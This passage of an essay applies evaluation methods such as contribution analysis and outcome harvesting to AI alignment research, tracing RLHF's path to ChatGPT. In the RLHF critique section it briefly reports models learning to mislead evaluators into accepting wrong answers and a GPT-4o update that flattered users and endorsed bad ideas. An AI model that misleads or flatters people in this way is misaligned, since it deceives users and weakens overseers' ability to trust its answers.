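# Complexity-aware alternatives to linear logic models for research impact

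## Logic models and the kinds of problem they fit

Programme evaluation is the systematic study of whether a planned activity, such as a health service, training course or research grant, achieves its aims. Governments, charities and research funders rely on it to decide what to keep funding and what to change. Evaluators often begin with a logic model, a diagram that runs in one direction from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to impact. Since the 1990s, they have also developed methods for work whose effects do not fit such a diagram well because they pass through many actors, create feedback loops and take unplanned forms. These complexity-aware methods include contribution analysis, outcome harvesting and realist evaluation.

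AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act safely and as their developers and users intend, is hard to evaluate. Part of its goal is to prevent accidents, so some of its success consists of things that don't happen. Much of its influence also seems to come through researchers' habits, the careers of the people it trains, and the law.

### A logic model for one paper

Suppose a foundation pays two researchers for a year to test a training method that makes a language model less likely to mislead its users. Their logic model might look like this:

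grant → experiments → paper → adoption by a developer → safer system

The grant is the input, the experiments are the activity, the paper is the output, adoption is the outcome and the safer system is the impact. Rogers (2008), in *Using Programme Theory to Evaluate Complicated and Complex Aspects of Interventions*, singles out a guide from the W. K. Kellogg Foundation, an American charity, as an especially influential source of this five-box layout. A theory of change goes further than the diagram by explaining how and why an activity should produce a result and stating the assumptions behind that explanation. Here, the stated assumptions would have to include that the developer's engineers read the paper, and that the method still works on models larger than those tested and is cheap enough to keep switched on.

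The diagram has real merits. Each arrow is a claim that someone can check, and if no developer has picked up the method after three years, the funder knows where the chain broke. But it also takes four things for granted:

- Effects run one way. In practice a developer who tries the method reports where it fails, and the next experiments start from there. The evaluator Michael Quinn Patton, whom Rogers quotes, observed that the links in such a chain tend to act on one another once a programme is running.
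- The activity is the main cause. Only one line leads into "adoption", although a rival paper, a public scandal or a new head of research may have pushed the developer the same way. Rogers warns that diagrams which leave out the setting and other programmes risk overstating what the activity did.
- Goals stay put. The evaluator chooses the measures at the start, so the team must still want in its third year what it wanted in its first. Writing in Nonprofit Quarterly, Patton describes innovators who never reach that point, because they keep changing the programme as they learn and as the world around it changes.
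- Effects are in proportion to effort. On this assumption twice the grant buys twice the safety. A second year of work may in fact add nothing, or it may carry the method past the point where everyone starts using it.

A funder can do harm by turning the boxes in a logic model into targets. Staff may then meet a target in a way that undercuts its purpose, which evaluators call goal displacement. For example, researchers might split one solid result into four thin papers. Rogers cites Joseph Wholey's view that managing by results from a simple logic model suits only a narrow range of work, such as the postal service, where people can agree on measurable goals and easily observe both what staff do and what comes of it. She advises reserving simple models for the parts of a programme that are tightly controlled and well understood, or treating them as rough sketches.

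### Recipes, rockets and children

The usual way of sorting such problems comes from Glouberman and Zimmerman (2002), who compare three tasks in *Complicated and Complex Systems*, a paper written for a Canadian commission on health care. Following a recipe is a simple problem because cooks have tested the recipe, following it takes no particular expertise, and a good recipe works every time. Sending a rocket to the moon is complicated. Formulae are necessary but often not enough, and experts from many fields have to coordinate. Still, rockets are similar in the ways that matter, so one successful launch raises confidence in the next. Raising a child is complex. Expertise can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient, and raising one child gives a parent experience but no assurance about the next.

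Glouberman and Zimmerman argued that health experts acknowledged the complexity of Medicare, Canada's public health insurance, but proposed solutions as if it were merely complicated. They retell the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost, far from where he dropped them, because the light is better there. Research evaluation makes a similar mistake when it relies on counts of papers and citations, which are easy to collect but come early in the chain from research to impact.

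Snowden and Boone (2007), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, present Cynefin, a framework that matches each kind of situation with a way for managers to act. In a simple context, everyone can see how cause leads to effect, so a manager puts the case in a known category and applies standard practice, as a bank clerk does when a borrower pays too little. In a complicated context, finding the link between cause and effect takes expertise, as with diagnosing a knocking engine, so analysis comes before action. In a complex context, people understand why things happened only in retrospect, so the framework advises managers to probe by running experiments that are safe to fail, watching what happens, and building on promising patterns. A chaotic context, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, has no stable link between cause and effect, and a leader must act first to restore some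 order. Snowden and Boone use "disorder" for situations where nobody can tell which of the other four contexts applies.

In discussing the Cynefin framework, Snowden and Boone say that the main temptation in a complex context is to demand a fail-safe plan with defined outcomes. A funder who insists on a complete logic model before the work starts is demanding such a plan.

Rogers brought the distinction into evaluation, but she applies it to aspects of a programme rather than to the programme as a whole. The campaign against river blindness in Africa involved eleven national governments, four international sponsors and many companies and charities, which made it complicated to run and evaluate. But scientists knew which parasitic worm caused the disease and how to interrupt its life cycle, so one logic model could serve for every country. Closed-circuit television in car parks, by contrast,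 may cut car theft by drawing more people into half-empty car parks, where their presence deters thieves, or by helping the police catch thieves, which works only if few others are waiting to take their place. An evaluator who averaged results across all car parks would miss both explanations.

Rogers distinguishes five such aspects. The examples in the table apply them to the imagined alignment project.

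| Aspect | Rogers's label | In the alignment project | Consequence for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several organisations run it | Complicated | Two universities and a developer share the experiments | More negotiation over what to measure and who collects the data |
| Several causal strands, all necessary | Complicated | The method must work, and it must also be cheap | Evidence on one strand alone says little |
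| Different strands in different settings | Complicated | One developer wants better test scores, another wants to satisfy a regulator | Record the setting; "what if we had not done it?" may mislead |
| Loops and tipping points | Complex | Each adopter publishes improvements that attract the next | Look early for small changes and keep tracking them |
| Emergent outcomes | Complex | The method fails, but other groups start using the team's test questions | Nobody can fix the before-and-after measures in advance |

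The labels help an evaluator choose what sort of diagram to draw and how much to trust it. Complicated aspects call for more causal strands in the diagram, or for a table showing which path works where. Emergent outcomes call for a series of diagrams that the evaluator redraws as the programme changes, and Rogers cautions against using even a detailed diagram as a formula for managing such work. In her later chapter in *Theories of Change in Reality* (2024), edited by Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell, she argues more bluntly that the "pipeline" from inputs to impact cannot represent what matters in a complex system, and that people should treat a theory of change as an aid to thinking, not a blueprint.

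Rogers's own examples show that loosening the diagram has drawbacks. The evaluators of Health Action Zones, a British scheme against health inequalities, tried to write theories of change for a programme with many partners, shifting aims and disputed causes. They concluded that this had stretched the approach until it became "methodologically and theoretically fragile". A review of European Social Fund evaluations in Finland found that evaluators facing similar difficulties fell back on outputs such as new networks and lost sight of unemployment, which the fund was meant to reduce. An alignment funder could make the same mistake by focusing on workshops.

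### Does the sorting hold up?

Most projects contain problems of all three kinds. Glouberman and Zimmerman note that a complex problem can contain simple and complicated ones but does not reduce to them. In the alignment project, running a standard set of tests on a finished model is close to following a recipe. Making the method work on a model a hundred times larger is more like building a rocket, since it takes several kinds of specialist and probably gets easier with each attempt. Persuading rival developers to expect each other to use the method is closer to raising a child. An evaluator could reasonably keep the logic model for the steps from grant to paper and use something else after that.

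A harder difficulty is that people classify the same problem differently. Glouberman and Zimmerman use a moon rocket as their standard example of a complicated problem. Snowden and Boone use Apollo 13, also a moon mission, to illustrate a complex one, at the moment when engineers had to improvise a rescue from whatever was on board. Both descriptions seem right for different moments in the same kind of undertaking, which favours Rogers's practice of labelling parts rather than the whole.

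Other disagreements come from self-interest. In *The new dynamics of strategy* (2003), an earlier and fuller account of Cynefin, Kurtz and Snowden report that people in the organisations they worked with compete to classify an unclear issue in the way that suits them. Those who like stable order want rules, experts want more research, and politicians want more contacts. The more important the issue, the harder each of them seems to push for the classification that makes their own skills count. The same would probably happen in alignment, with engineers treating slow adoption as a flaw in the tool and policy staff treating it as a lack of allies. Kurtz and Snowden make modest claims for the framework, valuing it mainly for its effect on how groups think and decide, and less for any empirical verification.

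Clear criteria can reduce the disagreement. In *Applying the intervention Complexity Assessment Tool to brief interventions*, two reviewers independently rated health programmes for long-term sedative users. Their ratings on four dimensions of complexity gave a kappa of 0.916, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team had settled two further dimensions beforehand. This result is encouraging, but the reviewers were colleagues rating brief interventions from study reports, and no budget depended on their ratings.

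Mowles raises a more radical doubt in *Complex, but not quite complex enough* (2014), arguing that human interaction is always complex and that evaluators have tamed the idea by treating it as one more tool to use when convenient. Broer, Bal and Pickersgill (2016), in *Problematisations of Complexity*, add that different ways of evaluating involve different notions of complexity, so how complex a programme looks depends partly on who evaluates it and how. The British government's *Supplementary Guide* on complexity in policy evaluation avoids a single definition.

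If Mowles is right, no programme that involves people has a truly simple part. But an evaluator can ask a narrower question and check whether one success makes the next more likely, a criterion from Glouberman and Zimmerman's table. If developers who adopted one safety method for known reasons adopt the next for the same reasons, adoption is at worst complicated, regardless of the theory. A logic model will not help if past cases do not help predict the next one.

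### Attribution, contribution and the counterfactual

Sorting problems tells an evaluator what to draw. It leaves open what to claim at the end. A counterfactual is what would have happened without the activity under judgement. If Y₁ stands for what happened with the activity and Y₀ for what would have happened without it, the effect of the activity is

effect = Y₁ − Y₀

Evaluators cannot observe Y₀, the outcome without the research, so they have to estimate it, for instance from a similar group that did not have the research. The difference may well be one of timing. Without the paper, the developer might have adopted the same method eight months later, in which case the effect is eight months of earlier use.

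Attribution is a claim that one activity caused a stated share or amount of a result, such as "The grant caused 40% of the fall in misleading answers." Contribution is a more modest claim that an activity was one of several causes that together produced a result, without a stated share.

Two invented cases show why the modest claim is sometimes the only one an evaluator can honestly make. In the first, the developer adopts the method because the paper showed that it works, because a former colleague of the researchers argued for it inside the company, and because a regulator had asked for evidence of safety. If any one of these causes had been missing, the company would have done nothing. The three form a causal package, a set of causes that are sufficient together but not individually. Under the formula, each is responsible for the whole adoption, so their shares add up to 300%. Splitting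 the credit into thirds would bring the total to 100%, but the split would be an accounting convention that provides no information about causes.

In the other case, two teams publish equivalent methods in the same month, and either paper alone would have persuaded the developer. Adoption would still have happened without one of them, so each paper's counterfactual effect is zero, even if the engineers worked directly from it. Rogers is referring to situations like this when she says that counterfactual argument may be inappropriate where there are alternative ways to reach an outcome.

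She is right about explanation, though probably not about funding. A foundation deciding whether to pay for a second team in a crowded area wants to know what its money changed, so it is useful to learn that the money changed nothing because the other team would have done the same work. Someone trying to understand how a safety method comes into use needs the history, including replaceable causes. Much of the disagreement between defenders of attribution and defenders of contribution comes from treating these two questions as one.

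### Direct impact and contributing factors

People in AI safety often ask how a research project lowers the risk of a disaster in a few steps, which amounts to asking for a logic model. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call it simplistic to require that all work show such a direct reduction. They base this on hazard analysis, the engineering study of how accidents happen. Older methods looked for a root cause and traced a chain of events from it to the failure. Engineers have since found that such chains leave out feedback, multiple causes and slow changes in an organisation, so they now ask how various factors contributed. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that insisting on a direct link between a paper and a particular failure assumes that causes are linear.

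The factors Hendrycks and Mazeika list include safety culture, the cost of safety features, the staff and computing power of safety teams, the rewards a field offers for safety work, pressure from competitors, and regulation. They quote a claim that safety culture, meaning the attitudes of a system's makers towards safety, is the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. Their worked example is anomaly detection, software that notices when a system behaves unusually. Its direct use fits a logic model well enough, since the detector spots odd behaviour and triggers a shutdown. But that model leaves out other possible benefits. A better detector may give fewer false alarms, so that operators keep taking alarms seriously, and it may make inspection cheaper, so that more of it gets done.

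Three indirect routes matter most for alignment research, and each matches something on that list. The first is field norms, which are practices that researchers or developers expect of one another without any legal duty. Hendrycks and Mazeika point to datasets and benchmarks that set a research goal for a whole community, and to precedents that become standards. The second is the movement of people, as when a junior author joins a developer's safety team and brings a way of working. The third is policy, since a test that began in a paper may later appear in a company's safety rules or in a statute. All three can lead to uptake, the use of a research result by someone other than its authors, which is usually the earliest point at which an outsider can check anything.

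An obvious objection is that indirect effects are easy to claim. Almost any machine-learning paper bears on some item in such a long list, whether by adding to the field's understanding, making a safety feature a little cheaper, or training a student who may one day join a safety team. Researchers can be embarrassed when their logic model fails, but rarely by a claim to have improved safety culture. BetterEvaluation notes that critics sometimes dismiss complexity as a trendy word for avoiding accountability. Hendrycks and Mazeika do include some safeguards. They warn that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire, they want research to improve the balance between safety and general capability, and they supply a worksheet for researchers to analyse the risks their paper addresses. But a worksheet that researchers fill in about their own paper mostly records what they hope. The evidence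 for the factors comes from accidents in older industries, so although it gives good reason to think that safety culture matters in AI too, it gives no reason to think that a given paper improved it.

So evaluators need methods that can trace an indirect effect but could also find none. The cases pair with these methods as follows.

| Method | Case | What a logic model would leave out |
|---|---|---|
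| Contribution analysis | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers | The other causes behind its success |
| Outcome harvesting | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and their spread into company policy and law | Results that nobody set as targets |
| Near-miss comparison of applicants just accepted and just rejected | AI safety training programmes | What the participants would have done anyway |
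| Causal loop diagrams | The growth of AI safety as a field | Funding, talent and credibility feeding one another |
| Realist evaluation | Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model | Why the same work found users in some places and not in others |
| Qualitative comparative analysis | A dozen alignment research programmes | Different combinations of conditions with the same result |
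| Developmental evaluation | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation | Goals that change along the way |
| Adaptive management and problem-driven iteration | Hunting rules and state reform | Plans that people revise as results come in |

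## Contribution analysis: the impact of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Contribution analysis is a method for judging whether an activity was one of several causes of a result. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who worked for the federal Auditor General, sketched it in 1999 and set out its six steps in 2001. Public bodies were reporting results without discussing whether their programmes had produced them, and at first Mayne only wanted managers to make the most credible case they could from data they already had. Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire (2011), in *Contribution Analysis Applied*, note that in these early papers he still considered experiments the best way to establish causation.

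*Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), a review of 53 publications, dates Mayne's growing scepticism about this to about 2008. By 2011 he was recommending contribution analysis for complex programmes, where he thought evaluators could not isolate a programme from its surroundings well enough to say what would have happened without it. He then needed another account of what a cause is.

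### Causes that work in packages

Mayne found one in the work of the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, argued against defining a cause as an event both necessary and sufficient for its effect. His best-known example is a short circuit that sets fire to a house. The short circuit is not enough by itself, because the fire also needs something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Nor is it necessary for house fires in general, since arson would do as well. Roughly:

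(short circuit AND flammable material AND no sprinkler) OR (arson AND …) → fire

The short circuit is a necessary part of the first bracket, which is enough to cause a fire. Philosophers call such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Evaluators usually call it a contributory cause, and call each bracket a causal package. In *Making causal claims*, Mayne (2012) applied the idea to programmes: a programme makes a difference if it was a necessary part of a package sufficient for the result.

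An evaluator therefore has to check whether the package was enough to produce the result, and whether the same package would have failed without the programme. The second check is a small counterfactual, which is in tension with Mayne's 2011 statement that his method makes no counterfactual argument. *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (Palenberg, 2023) describes how Mayne's thinking shifted on whether the method could, or should, answer such questions. The counterfactual is narrow in practice, because the evaluator removes one cause from one package and doesn't have to imagine every other way the result might have come about.

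Mayne (2008), in *Contribution Analysis*, a four-page brief that many evaluators still use, gives four conditions for a contribution claim:

1. The programme has a reasoned theory of change, with plausible assumptions that at least some of the main people involved accept.
2. The programme did what it planned to do.
3. The expected chain of results occurred.
4. The evaluator has examined other influences, and has either shown that they made no significant contribution or acknowledged what they did contribute.

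The less people already know, the further down the chain an evaluator has to gather evidence. In a vaccination programme it may be enough to show that nurses gave the injections, because earlier programmes have established that immunity follows. Alignment research has no such body of settled results, so the evaluator has to gather evidence much further along.

### Step 1: a question with an answer

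Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has probably been used more in practice than any other technique from alignment research, but people who care about alignment disagree about whether it did any good.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), working at OpenAI and DeepMind, described the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. So a person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r that predicts those choices:

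probability that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The first program then practises by trial and error to earn high scores, while people keep comparing its newer attempts. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

Mayne's first step is to settle on a causal question that can be answered. In his brief, he prefers questions such as whether it is reasonable to conclude that a programme made a difference. Here we might ask, "Did research on RLHF make a difference to whether widely used language models do what their users ask?" "How much of ChatGPT's success is due to RLHF?" is a bad question to start with, because shares of credit are arbitrary whenever causes work jointly.

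The evaluator also has to decide how sure the answer must be. A foundation considering whether to fund more research on training methods needs firmer evidence than someone writing a history. Mayne also asks whether the programme was big enough to have plausibly made an important contribution. Size is a much worse guide for research than for, say, road building, because other people can copy a method for almost nothing. RLHF would seem to fail Mayne's test, since the original paper had six authors and the industry spends billions.

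### Step 2: the theory of change and its risks

The second step adds assumptions and risks to each link of the chain and sorts results by how much influence the programme has over them. Researchers control what their paper contains, directly influence the people they work with, and only indirectly influence everyone else.

| Link | Assumption | Main risk | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper → language models | Comparisons work for text as well as for robots and games | People can't judge text reliably | Direct |
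| Language experiments → a commercial model | The gains hold for customers' varied requests | The model loses other skills | Direct |
| Commercial model → mass-market chatbot | Poor instruction-following was what had kept the public away | The public was waiting for something else | Indirect |
| Chatbot → normal practice at other developers | Rivals can copy the method and want to | A cheaper method replaces it | Indirect |
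| Normal practice → safer AI | Training on people's approval also makes a model safer | Models learn to please; commercial progress outruns safety work | Indirect |

The theory should also include outside influences, such as scale (bigger models with more training data), supervised instruction tuning (training a model to imitate good answers to instructions) and commercial demand.

### Step 3: the evidence already on record

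The early links are easy to document because the same people worked on them. In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Christiano applied the method to the language model GPT-2. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) then trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Judges preferred summaries from its model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reference summaries written by people 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

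*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, which OpenAI had been selling to software developers since 2020, to produce InstructGPT. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by hired labellers. They then had labellers rank several answers to the same request, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and trained the language model to score well with the reward model. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when it had a text to work from. However, it scored somewhat lower on standard language tests, and when told to write something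 toxic, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had trained ChatGPT using the InstructGPT method, with slight differences in data collection. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

Later methods kept the preference comparisons but changed other parts of the process. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) used a model instead of human labellers to judge which answers were less harmful, based on a list of written principles. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) dropped the separate reward model and fitted the language model directly to people's choices, using the same preference formula. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) gained its mathematical skill through training with automatic checks of its answers, without human judges, but its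 developers still used a reward model of human preferences for general requests. The influence of the 2017 work is therefore clear, although it now matters less for some abilities.

### Step 4: testing the rivals

In the fourth step, the evaluator assembles the contribution story and looks for its weak links. Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019), in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects*, suggest checking dates first, since a rival explanation fails if the change came before its supposed cause. Here, that check rules out little. OpenAI had customers before InstructGPT existed, so customer demand remains a possible explanation for it. Other groups had published supervised instruction tuning by 2021, which was too late to explain why OpenAI was training on preferences in 2019 but early enough that it could explain ChatGPT.

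Scale, the easiest rival explanation to assess, can't explain why labellers preferred a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 to GPT-3 itself. But it does explain most of the models' knowledge. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it, according to OpenAI's technical report (2023). Scale and RLHF seem to contribute jointly, with scale supplying the ability and RLHF making the model use it on request.

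Commercial demand is also part of the causal package, although it doesn't determine which technique will meet it. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from customers' requests, and OpenAI had a clear financial reason to make GPT-3 easier to use.

Supervised tuning is the serious rival explanation because it was already part of the training process. If imitating good answers would have been enough, RLHF was not a necessary part of the causal package and the claim fails at that link. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had gone through only the imitation stage, and labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. This is good evidence that RLHF improved the answers, but it doesn't show that the improvement made millions of people sign up.

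### Steps 5 and 6: more evidence, and a narrower claim

The fifth step is to gather new evidence where the story is weakest, which here is the link between a better commercial model and a mass-market chatbot. Mayne suggests, among other things, looking at how a programme varied between times and places, and chatbots offer some variation of this kind.

Some of the evidence counts against RLHF. According to OpenAI's own list of models, text-davinci-002, available from early 2022, was trained only to imitate labellers' answers and model answers that labellers had given the top score. It was already a usable assistant, although the scores are a form of human feedback, so the comparison is imperfect. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Judges rated its answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003,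 the successor that did use RLHF, in 65% of cases.

A comparison with another chatbot supports the claim that RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a free public chatbot about as large as GPT-3 but trained without RLHF. It drew attention mostly for embarrassing remarks. A free chat interface was evidently not enough for success, though Meta's underlying model was also weaker than OpenAI's. An evaluator with access to the company could gather stronger evidence by interviewing the people who decided to release ChatGPT, or by comparing how long users kept using RLHF and imitation-only versions of the same chatbot.

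In the last step, the evaluator revises the claim to fit the evidence. RLHF research was one reason OpenAI's models followed instructions as well as they did in 2022, along with a large pretrained model, written demonstrations and paying customers. It plausibly helped make ChatGPT popular, but nobody has shown that it was necessary. The final link, that RLHF as normal practice makes AI safer, remains an assumption, and some people in the field think it makes AI less safe.

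### Did RLHF do more good than harm?

Critics of RLHF argue that it made language models profitable. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. If alignment researchers supplied the method that made the models profitable, they may have shortened the time left to make advanced AI safe.

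Christiano defended his 2017 to 2020 work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers needed the basic method to work before they could study the harder problem of training models on tasks that people can't evaluate. He thought the commercial effect was small, because imitation worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back would have hidden what the models could do and led to a more abrupt jump later. But he warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

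Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong where the essay appeared, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano disagreed, attributing ChatGPT's success mainly to its design as a conversational assistant, its easy access, and a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect. Habryka doubted that, since RLHF is more flexible and gave OpenAI finer control over what the model would say, including the kind of offensive remarks that had caused earlier chatbots to fail.

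The main disagreement is over the same weak link as in step 5. Text-davinci-002 and *LIMA* support Christiano, and BlenderBot 3 gives some support to Habryka. Christiano seems to have the stronger case on how well a model can be made to answer, but Habryka has a fair point about whether a company would risk releasing it to the public.

If, as Christiano argues, imitation would have produced much the same chatbot, RLHF deserves little blame for the boom and little credit for making chatbots follow instructions. Anyone who wants to credit RLHF without blaming it has to find a benefit that doesn't depend on ChatGPT's usefulness. Christiano offers one, the groundwork for research on harder kinds of oversight, which an evaluator would have to trace separately.

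Another criticism is that RLHF rewards whatever people approve of, whether or not it is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators a few minutes to check each answer. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a text and 18% on programming problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said that a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Defenders of RLHF can cite the main signal's effect as evidence that rewards can also limit flattery.

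By 2025 and 2026, experiments and product failures had made the criticism about approval hard to deny, and the debate over it had moved to how to repair the method. The criticism about timing was no closer to being resolved, because nobody can rerun 2022 without RLHF. Developers' growing use of automatically checked rewards hasn't settled it, since Christiano's side can take this as a sign that commercial progress never depended on RLHF, and his critics can reply that the money for that progress arrived after ChatGPT.

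### Choosing between research agendas

A foundation that can fund another year of work on either training methods or interpretability, but not both, would like to know which contributes more. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, says that contribution analysis does not by itself estimate the relative importance of causes, let alone their size, and that the question of importance probably has no quantitative answer. The fourth condition for a contribution claim is therefore weaker than it sounds, because an evaluator can acknowledge that scale and demand mattered without being able to say whether they mattered more than the research. *Tools and Tips* (2021), from Itad, a consultancy that uses the method, likewise calls it unsuitable for questions about return on investment.

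Mayne's suggestion is to decide what "important" means before comparing anything, and he offers several readings. Applied to RLHF, they give different answers:

- Perceived influence: ask the engineers. They would probably rank RLHF high, although those who worked on it are hardly neutral.
- Role in the change: RLHF shaped behaviour while pretraining supplied ability, and there is no common scale for the two.
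- Money spent: pretraining wins easily.
- Constraints removed: RLHF comes out well if the chief obstacle in 2022 was that capable models ignored what people asked of them, and badly if it was the lack of a free chat window.

Ton and colleagues are a little more hopeful about quantifying impact. They describe an evaluation that produced low and high estimates of the jobs created by a business support programme in Ethiopia. The evaluators surveyed supported and unsupported firms, estimated the difference in profit growth, and used case studies to limit the effect to sectors where the programme had improved performance. They then put the resulting range into a model of the whole economy. They could do this because there were many firms, some of them unsupported, whereas ChatGPT was a single event with no comparison group. Some individual links in its causal chain have been measured, such as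 the 85% preference for InstructGPT, but these measurements can't be converted into months of faster progress or a lower risk of disaster. Ton and colleagues also say that when factors work only in combination, it is impossible to estimate the size of one factor's effect.

For a funder, the most serious weakness of contribution analysis is that it gives no reason to prefer one agenda over another when both pass all four conditions. Past contribution is also a poor guide to the next grant. RLHF needed a few committed researchers in 2017, but large companies now pay for that kind of work themselves, so a foundation's money would probably change less. The method can still show which links held and which didn't. The RLHF case suggests asking who will take a new training method from the paper into a product, since the same few people did so for RLHF, and whether a simpler method would work nearly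 as well.

### Good and poor practice

Standards have loosened as contribution analysis has become more popular. Nielsen and Lemire cite a suspicion that some evaluations are contribution analyses in name only, and the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that its own evaluations used the method too little or inconsistently. The World Bank's later *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (2026), by Giel Ton and three other practitioners, keeps Mayne's six steps but expects evaluators to repeat them and move back and forth between them.

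The World Bank advises evaluators to explain how a change happened before asking where the programme fits in. Following this advice would change how most researchers describe their impact. An evaluator who starts from the 2017 paper and works forwards will find RLHF at every step. Rival explanations are much harder to overlook when the evaluator starts from the sudden popularity of chatbots in 2022, because that soon leads to the free release, the written demonstrations, and LaMDA, a chatbot that Google had trained by other means and kept from the public.

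The World Bank also wants evaluators to revise the theory of change as evidence comes in, until it explains what happened. This is sensible, but an evaluator who can keep revising the theory can end up with one that fits anything, so the original version and the reasons for each change need to stay on record. Nielsen and Lemire have drafted standards that would help. They ask evaluators to explain why they tested some links and not others, to test rival explanations openly, and to report how the theory changed. They also recommend a table that lists each piece of evidence with its source, its strength, and whether it confirms or refutes a link. *LIMA* would have to appear in such a table as evidence against RLHF, whereas a narrative might leave it out.

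The World Bank holds that including people with different views at each step improves the analysis, but Mayne, in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019), insisted that the opinions of the people involved are not central to a contribution claim. Both can be right if those people help to build the theory and suggest rival explanations, and evaluators use other evidence to choose between them. Christiano's essay is useful in this way. He had inside knowledge of the work but also a reputation at stake, so his judgement that the commercial effect was small is a hypothesis to test against the models.

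Doing all this properly takes a lot of work. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes one of the better examples, Delahais and Toulemonde's study of whether two research centres had contributed to sustainable forestry in the Congo Basin. The evaluators set out five routes by which research might have had an effect, interviewed 65 people, read 130 documents and carried out three case studies. A separate reviewer then checked the main findings. They concluded that the centres had their greatest effect through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. Alignment researchers also hope to have an effect through indirect routes like these. Delahais and Toulemonde have written elsewhere that the method takes so much effort that they can't promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions at a time. A funder with a dozen alignment projects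 could probably fund this kind of analysis for one or two of them.

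## Outcome harvesting: from capability evaluations to company safety policies and law

Outcome harvesting is a method for identifying what a programme has changed when nobody could list its results in advance. The evaluator collects evidence of changes in what other people and institutions do, then works backwards to assess whether the programme contributed to each one. Unlike contribution analysis, outcome harvesting can begin without a theory of change or a particular result to explain, and it usually covers many results in little depth.

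*Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012), a brief for the Ford Foundation, compares the method to forensic science, which also starts from what has happened and looks for who or what was involved. It defines an outcome as a change in the behaviour, relationships, actions, policies or practices of a person, group or institution. A programme's own publications therefore don't count as outcomes, and greater awareness of a problem counts only if someone has acted differently because of it.

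### The six steps

1. Design: the evaluator and the people who will use the findings agree on a question, and on how much detail and proof they need.
2. Draft: the evaluator searches reports, press releases and other records for changes, and writes a short statement of each.
3. Engage: the programme's staff correct the drafts and add outcomes that the documents missed.
4. Substantiate: people outside the programme who know about an outcome say whether they agree with the statement.
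5. Analyse: the evaluator sorts the outcomes and looks for patterns that answer the question.
6. Support use: the evaluator helps the users discuss what to do, but rarely recommends a decision, since users also have to weigh money, politics and law.

An outcome statement records who changed what, when and where, and how the programme contributed. Many statements also explain why the change matters. In one of Wilson-Grau and Britt's examples, the Palestinian Authority revived an employment fund in 2009. A coalition against poverty had contributed by following up a research report on unemployment with talks with the government and a campaign that mobilised 1.2 million people. Each statement has to be specific enough for a stranger to check. When a draft credited a women's rights group with inspiring a new fund in the United States, the evaluator asked who had created the fund, when and where,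 and whether the group had done anything more active than publish a report.

To substantiate an outcome, Wilson-Grau and Britt suggest giving an outsider a form with two questions, one about the change and one about the contribution. The outsider ticks "fully agree", "partially agree" or "disagree" for each. Their sample form concerns a women's rights campaigner whom Iran released in September 2011 after five months in prison. An international association said it had coordinated the groups working for her release. Many people could confirm that Iran released her, but probably only Iranian officials could say why. Most harvests of policy work have the same problem, because the people who know why a decision was made are often hard to reach or have reasons not to be frank.

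The method can handle very large programmes if the statements are short. Three evaluators harvested 653 outcomes from 61 groups funded by a United Nations trust fund on violence against women. They described each change in a sentence or two and each contribution at about the same length.

### Barnes's case for evaluations

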